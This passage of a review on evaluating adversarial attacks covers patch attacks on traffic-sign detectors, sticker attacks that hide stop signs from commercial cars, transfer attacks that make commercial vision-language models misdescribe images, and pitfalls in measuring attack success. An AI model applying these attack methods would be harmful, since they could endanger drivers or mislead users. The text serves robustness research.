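Simulations can overstate success even when the attacker knows the victim model. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they worked out the perspective and two lighting values, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which render a patch $P$ as $\alpha P+\beta$. They chose the perspective and lighting methods by comparing rendered patches with 44 photographs of real patches.

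They also ran the kind of synthetic test common in earlier work, which pastes one clean picture of each sign at random onto background photographs and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. In both tests, the attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch for each type of sign. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Patch size (inches) | Faster R-CNN, synthetic | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, synthetic | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, synthetic | DINO, realistic |
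|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 72.6 | 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 | 99.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

The synthetic test overstates the success rate of the smallest patches by 29 to 50 percentage points and that of the largest by 13 to 18. It also does not predict which types of sign are easiest to attack. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed, but this applies mainly to the smaller patches. The largest patches, which are close in size to those used in earlier physical attacks, still succeed more than 80% of the time.

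Lighting explains a good part of the gap. Removing the lighting adjustment raised attack success on the realistic images by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Perspective mattered less. Adding random colour changes and noise to the attacker's averaging made almost no difference.

Adversarial training cut the smallest patch's success rate to 5.1% on Faster R-CNN, 12.7% on YOLOF and 0.1% on DINO. Making a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate against these trained detectors to only 3–28%. Hingun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the detectors are truly robust.

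### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

Morgulis and colleagues had fooled only one production car with their printed signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars more generally, using four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits.

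Researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a car, with two surrogate models for each. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, driving past each three times. Every car recognised every clean sign it supported. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, hid the sign every time, and the other 28 never did.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The original figures also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the two successes came from attacks with reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Errors in rebuilding the attacks probably don't explain the gap, since the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models used to build them.

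One reason for the gap is that research papers usually average success over video frames, while a car's system can remember a sign. Three of the four cars still remembered one that had been visible for a second and then out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach. If $f_j$ is the chance of hiding the sign during interval $j$, and each interval is long enough for the car to detect and store it, the chance of hiding it from the driver is

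$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

An attack that works 80% of the time in each of five intervals therefore succeeds overall only 33% of the time. On six unseen research detectors, this correction reduced the average success of the three attacks from 39.1% to 12.6%. It also lowered the success of attacks with full access to the model, in one case from 56.8% to 6.6%. Memory makes attacks that create a false sign more successful, because a single detection is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test false-sign attacks on the cars.

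Memory can't be the whole explanation. One car showed no memory of a sign after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that did show memory. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' models probably matter too, but the manufacturers keep those models secret.

The formula may also be too pessimistic because it treats the intervals as independent. In the car tests, each attack worked on all three drives or on none, which suggests success depends on lasting features of the print and the car. An attack that succeeds early in the approach may then be likely to keep succeeding.

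The tests may understate the attack's success at normal speeds. For safety, the cars drove at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park, taking about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 35 miles per hour, they would take about 3 seconds and have far fewer chances to detect the sign. The study's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every sale by five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four.

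### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. Tests on commercial models use digital files, so the perturbation has to transfer to an unknown model but doesn't have to survive printing. A targeted attack succeeds if the model describes the content the attacker chose.

*DarkLLM* (2026) reports how often an earlier method, M-Attack, achieved this on several models.

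| Model | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 42 |

The newer model did better in both families, but GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-4.1, so its age may not be the reason. All the figures are whole percentages, which suggests the test used about 100 images. If so, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the difference between the two Gemini models could be chance.

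*SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that claims a higher success rate in its title, over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Such rates are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the images, the surrogates and the rule for deciding whether a description matches the target.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributed this to the larger difference between surrogate and victim. It therefore added input diversity and several surrogates to every attack it tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. With both additions, an earlier attack, Attack-Bard, succeeded in 45.7% of cases on GPT-4o. The paper's own method outperformed earlier attacks on all three models.

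The evidence for some more recent models consists of selected examples. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 and a GPT model describing an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza as elephants. It calls the GPT model GPT-5 in some places and GPT-5.5 in others. These examples prove that such errors happen but don't show how often.

The alterations are sometimes noticeable, even to the models. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) tested Gemini-2.5 and Claude-4.5, and some of the sample replies it prints mention a painterly texture or a swirling, dream-like filter over the whole image.

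## How to judge a claim that an attack is robust or transfers

An attack can have a high success rate because it is strong, but also because the victim models resemble the surrogate, the attack used extra computation, or the victim would have misclassified the images anyway. Readers can check seven things before accepting a claim.

1. The victims belong to several model families, and none of them helped to build or tune the attack.
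2. A test of robustness includes transformations that the optimisation did not.
3. Competing attacks had the same number of gradient evaluations.
4. The victim read the examples from saved image files.
5. The study names the exact model weights, and they are current.
6. The results cover several random seeds.
7. The victim's error on unaltered inputs appears beside the success rate.

### Victims from different families

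An attack's success on one victim model is a poor guide to its success on another. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one attack built on ViT and designed to transfer between transformers fools the convolutional network VGG-16 in 87.0% of cases, but the transformers PiT and Swin in only 13.3% and 8.4%.

An average over many victims hides such gaps, and the benchmark's averages also include the surrogate. The table recomputes some of them without it. The last row shows an attack crafted on four networks at once, so four of its thirteen columns are for surrogates.

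| Attack | Printed average (%) | Unseen models and defences only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| SU (targeted) | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Plain ensemble of four surrogates | 66.8 | 52.2 |

Including the surrogate in the average success rate can reverse a ranking. IAA, which modifies the activation functions and skip connections of its surrogate, ResNet-50, has a reported average of 48.1%. MTA, which trains its own surrogate, has 47.0%. But IAA fools ResNet-50 every time, while MTA fools it in 68.7% of cases. Without ResNet-50, IAA's average falls to 43.7% and MTA's to 45.2%, which puts MTA ahead.

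The choice of surrogate can also make an attack look better than it is. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) guarded against this in TA-Bench, an early benchmark presented in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used ten networks as both surrogates and victims (five convolutional networks, four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention). For each attack, they reported the average, best and worst results across all surrogates.

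Attacks that use several surrogates and then refine the example by querying the victim need the same scrutiny. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examined eight of these attacks, whose original versions used between 3 and 20 surrogates. It varied how closely the surrogates resembled the victim, included robust victims, and added simple baselines that send no queries.

In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues tested published attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks failed to generalise to the harder cases and did worse than the baselines, and queries helped little or not at all. These results apply to attacks said to need only a few queries, not to those that search with thousands of queries and no surrogate.

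### Held-out transformations

Athalye and colleagues tested their examples under new random transformations drawn from the same distribution they had used to build the examples. Such a test can detect overfitting to particular draws, but not whether the distribution resembles what a real camera does. To check that, the tester has to use conditions that weren't used to build the examples, for instance by optimising over rotation and scale and then testing under compression, or by testing with a different printer and camera.

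Readers can easily miss that a test matches the attack. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) compared 23 transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs at a budget of 16/255. One of them, DIM, succeeded every time against a defence that also resizes and pads images at random, and both enlarged the image by up to 10%.

In this case the match hardly mattered, because plain PGD also beat the defence in 98.2% of cases, apparently because the defence was placed in front of the surrogate itself. PGD's success rate was 100% against two other preprocessing defences, but at most 79.6% on any undefended model not used to craft the examples. These figures therefore suggest that preprocessing does little to protect a network the attacker already has, but they are weak evidence about how well it protects an unknown network.

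### Equal computation

Attacks that average over many copies of the image often look better than older ones that use a single copy. Zhao and colleagues compared DIM, SIM, Admix, variance tuning and a version of TIM that shifts the image instead of blurring the gradient, giving each attack the same number of copies. DIM, one of the two oldest, transferred better than its successors.

This differs from the ranking in the 2026 benchmark, which places DIM below variance tuning, Admix and many others. The number of gradients each attack computes explains the difference. In a ten-step attack, DIM with one copy computes 10 gradients, while variance tuning at its usual setting computes about 200. The table compares the two attacks when their computation is unequal and when it is closer to equal.

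| Test | DIM (%) | Variance tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, 1 copy against 20 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, 20 copies each | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| 2026 benchmark, 10 gradients against about 200 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| 2026 benchmark, DIM with several copies (DEM) | 68.1 | 52.7 |

The first two rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues. DIM trails by about three points with one copy in both studies, but with more copies it leads by 8 points in one and 15 in the other. The gradient counts for the benchmark are estimates from the attacks' usual settings.

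Zhao and colleagues did not test L2T, BSR, OPS or MEF, so their results don't establish that DIM beats every attack at equal computation. All four beat DEM in the benchmark, but it is unknown how much of that lead would remain if the attacks used the same number of gradients.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's success to the diversity of its copies, which they measure by how much the transformation changes the surrogate's score for its top label. The change was 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for the shifts and 0.00009 for variance tuning. This measure is consistent with DIM's first place but not with the order of the methods behind it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, variance tuning beat the shifts on both Inception-v3 (67.1% against 63.0%) and ViT (35.9% against 34.5%), although its measured diversity was almost twenty times lower.

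TA-Bench equalised computation differently, by allowing every attack one altered copy of the input per step. Li and colleagues searched combinations of input changes and optimisers, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their best combination added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the input, and used a variant of momentum. It cut the victim models' average accuracy to 42.4%.

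Adding SIM's brightness changes weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.1%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.1%. But each step used only one copy, so neither method could average over copies as its designers intended. Three kinds of momentum gave results within 0.04 points of one another, so claims that one improves on another deserve suspicion. Li and colleagues also found that shifting the image itself worked better than blurring the gradient.

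Giving every attack the same number of steps can also be unfair. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, momentum attacks levelled off within ten steps and sometimes got worse after that, while other kinds needed about 50. The fairest comparison plots success on unseen models against the total number of gradients computed. This still leaves out the computation used to train a generator, a network that produces perturbations with only one forward pass per image once trained.

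### Saved files and current weights

Wang and colleagues note that several studies test examples without first rounding the pixel values as saving to an ordinary image file would. They recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing. Saving as PNG only rounds the values, but JPG compression changes them further, so a study should name the format and, for JPG, the compression quality.

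The victim's preprocessing belongs in the test too. A deployed ResNet-50, for example, may resize an image to 256 × 256 pixels and then crop it to 224 × 224. Li and colleagues built I-FGSM examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on victims that had classified all the clean images correctly. The victims' average accuracy on the adversarial examples was 86.2% without this preprocessing and 87.8% with it. The attack's success rate was therefore 13.8% without the step and 12.2% with it, so skipping it overstated the attack by about an eighth.

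A study should record the exact version of the model weights it uses, because models with the same architecture can differ in robustness. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which are more robust than the old ones. They recommend the library's current default, but that default can change again.

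The same attack can score very differently in two studies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the plain iterated attack fools Inception-v3 in 17.7% of cases in the 2026 benchmark, but in 43.6% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The images differ, and the number of steps and the model weights probably do too. A new attack that scores 40% is far above the first baseline but below the second, so its designers have to rerun the baselines themselves.

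### Seeds and sample size

According to Zhao and colleagues, none of the original papers on the 23 attacks they tested included a statistical analysis. They ran each attack five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no randomness. For the other seven, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

This variation is small, but it reflects only the randomness inside the attack. The choice of images adds more variation. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±10 with 100.

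A comparison of two attacks on the same images can be more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, attack A alone fools the victim on 60 and attack B alone on 40. A leads by 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is

$$\frac{\sqrt{60+40}}{1000}=1\ \text{percentage point}.$$

The lead is two standard errors, which is only borderline evidence that A is better. A table of success rates doesn't show how often the attacks disagree, so authors need to publish the result for each image or at least these two counts.

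A hundred photographs of one printed adversarial example cover many viewpoints but only one run of the optimisation and one run of the printer. To show that a physical attack method works reliably, researchers need several prints made from separate runs.

### The victim's ordinary errors

In the 2026 benchmark, every untargeted attack except two scores between 38% and 51% on the adversarially trained model, perhaps mostly because of the model's ordinary errors. Wang and colleagues don't print its error on clean images, so the benchmark can't confirm this. Zhao and colleagues do print it for their defended models, which makes the correction possible. If a model errs on a share $e$ of clean images and a share $s$ of attacked ones, the attack has changed at least

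$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

of the correct answers into wrong ones. (The true share is higher if the perturbation also corrects some of the model's mistakes.) The table applies this formula to two adversarially trained models. One was trained on perturbations limited by the $L_\infty$ norm and the other on perturbations limited by the $L_2$ norm. CDA uses a trained generator, and RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

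| Attack | $L_\infty$-trained: error (%) | Correct answers changed, at least (%) | $L_2$-trained: error (%) | Correct answers changed, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | – | 23.0 | – |
| PGD | 22.1 | 0 | 61.2 | 49.6 |
| Momentum | 22.6 | 0.5 | 64.9 | 54.4 |
| DIM | 22.9 | 0.9 | 62.3 | 51.0 |
| CDA | 26.0 | 4.9 | 73.2 | 65.2 |
| RFA | 62.0 | 51.2 | 87.3 | 83.5 |

Nearly all of PGD's apparent 22% success rate on the $L_\infty$-trained model comes from inputs the model misclassifies even without an attack. The $L_2$-trained model has almost the same clean error, but the attack causes most of the errors counted as successes there. The raw success rates of most attacks on the $L_\infty$-trained model therefore give almost no information about the attacks.

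The benchmark uses a different adversarially trained model, so its clean error may be higher or lower than 22%. If it were 39%, momentum's 40.6% would mean the attack changed at least 2.6% of the correct answers, and OPS's 60.9% would mean it changed at least 36%. Running the model once on the 1,000 clean images would show its actual clean error.

A tester can use only images that every victim model classifies correctly when clean, as Li and colleagues did with 5,000 photographs. This makes the success rate easier to interpret, but it favours images that are easy to classify.

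Tests on commercial services also need a random-noise control. Zhao and colleagues sent 100 images per attack to Google Cloud Vision and counted a success whenever the top label changed. Plain PGD succeeded on 55% of the images and the strongest generator on 94%. A service with many overlapping labels might switch from one reasonable label to another after a harmless change, so the 55% may include changes that no user would call errors. Adding random noise of the same size to the images would give a baseline rate to subtract.

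### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

Two attacks with the same $L_\infty$ limit can produce images that look quite different. Zhao and colleagues compared all their attacks on five measures of image difference. The table gives two of these measures for a limit of 16 brightness levels. The root-mean-square change is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio they report. LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's internal features, and a higher value means a more noticeable difference. The last two columns give success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for every attack except CDA and RFA.

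| Attack | Root-mean-square change (levels) | LPIPS | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6 | 21.2 |
| DIM | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0 | 36.9 |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7 | 31.4 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.226 | 77.7 | 73.3 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2 | 82.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that better transfer may reduce stealth, and nearly all their attacks were more visible than PGD. DIM is an exception, gaining 19 points over PGD on DenseNet-121 and 16 on ViT with practically no increase in either measure. Its gains therefore can't be due to a larger total change, which Chen and colleagues found behind other gains.

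The user study supports the finding that visibility differs. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged 3,000 pairs of images, choosing the one that looked better or calling the two similar in quality. They rated the images from generators worst. The pairs came from only ten photographs, and people unfamiliar with adversarial examples might notice less, so the study is better evidence for the ranking than for how visible the changes are in everyday use.

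Which attack transfers better can also depend on the budget. At 16/255, CDA beats DIM on all four undefended models that Zhao and colleagues tested. At 8/255, DIM beats CDA on all four, including 91.6% against 45.4% on DenseNet-121, and has the lower LPIPS (0.062 against 0.103). A claim that one attack transfers better than another therefore needs results at several budgets. Comparing the attacks at equal LPIPS, by lowering the more visible one's budget, would be fairer than comparing them only at an equal $L_\infty$ limit.

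### What a failed attack shows about a defence

A successful attack proves that the defended model makes at least that error, but a failed attack proves only that this attack, with its surrogate, budget and computation, did not find one. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack within the same budget.

The image-cleaning defences NRP and DiffPure show how much these can differ. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

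| Attack | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| PGD | 78.9 | 13.1 |
| DIM | 81.4 | 16.1 |
| CDA | 3.9 | 62.0 |
| RFA | 21.0 | 69.4 |

A tester who used only PGD and DIM would conclude that DiffPure works and NRP doesn't, while one who used only CDA would conclude the opposite. With NRP, there are even fewer errors on images attacked with CDA than on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to NRP's training on broad, smooth perturbations like those of CDA, and to DiffPure's adding and removing fine-grained noise, which leaves broad patterns in place.

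DiffPure had been a leading defence against attackers with full access to the model, so its weakness against attackers with no access is striking. However, Zhao and colleagues used an attack budget of 16/255, four times the one in Liu and Wei's ImageNet tests, and they report results at 8/255 only for undefended models. Their experiment shows that DiffPure fails against large, smooth perturbations, but not how it would do against the same attacks at 4/255.

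A long series of failed attacks calls for the same caution. On the $L_\infty$-trained model, every attack but one left the error between 21.7% and 26.0%, close to the 22.2% on clean images. The exception, RFA, raised it to 62.0% by using a surrogate that was also adversarially trained. None of the failed attacks used a suitable surrogate, so trying another dozen with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate would probably have changed little.

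A useful evaluation includes both fine and smooth perturbations, and both ordinary and robust surrogates. The tester should count an image as broken if any of the attacks fools the model on it, because an attacker needs only one that works. Transfer attacks alone aren't enough when the tester has the defended model. An attack that uses the model's own gradients and is adapted to any randomness or preprocessing may find errors that transfer attacks miss.

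When an attack fails in every trial, the number of trials determines how high its success rate could still be. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, but after only three failures it could be as high as 63%. In the tests on commercial cars, most of the printed stickers failed on all three drives, which is good evidence that they were unreliable but not that they could never work.

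Ruling out every attack takes a mathematical proof. Randomised smoothing can provide one for an individual image, guaranteeing with high probability that no perturbation below a certain $L_2$ length changes the model's answer.
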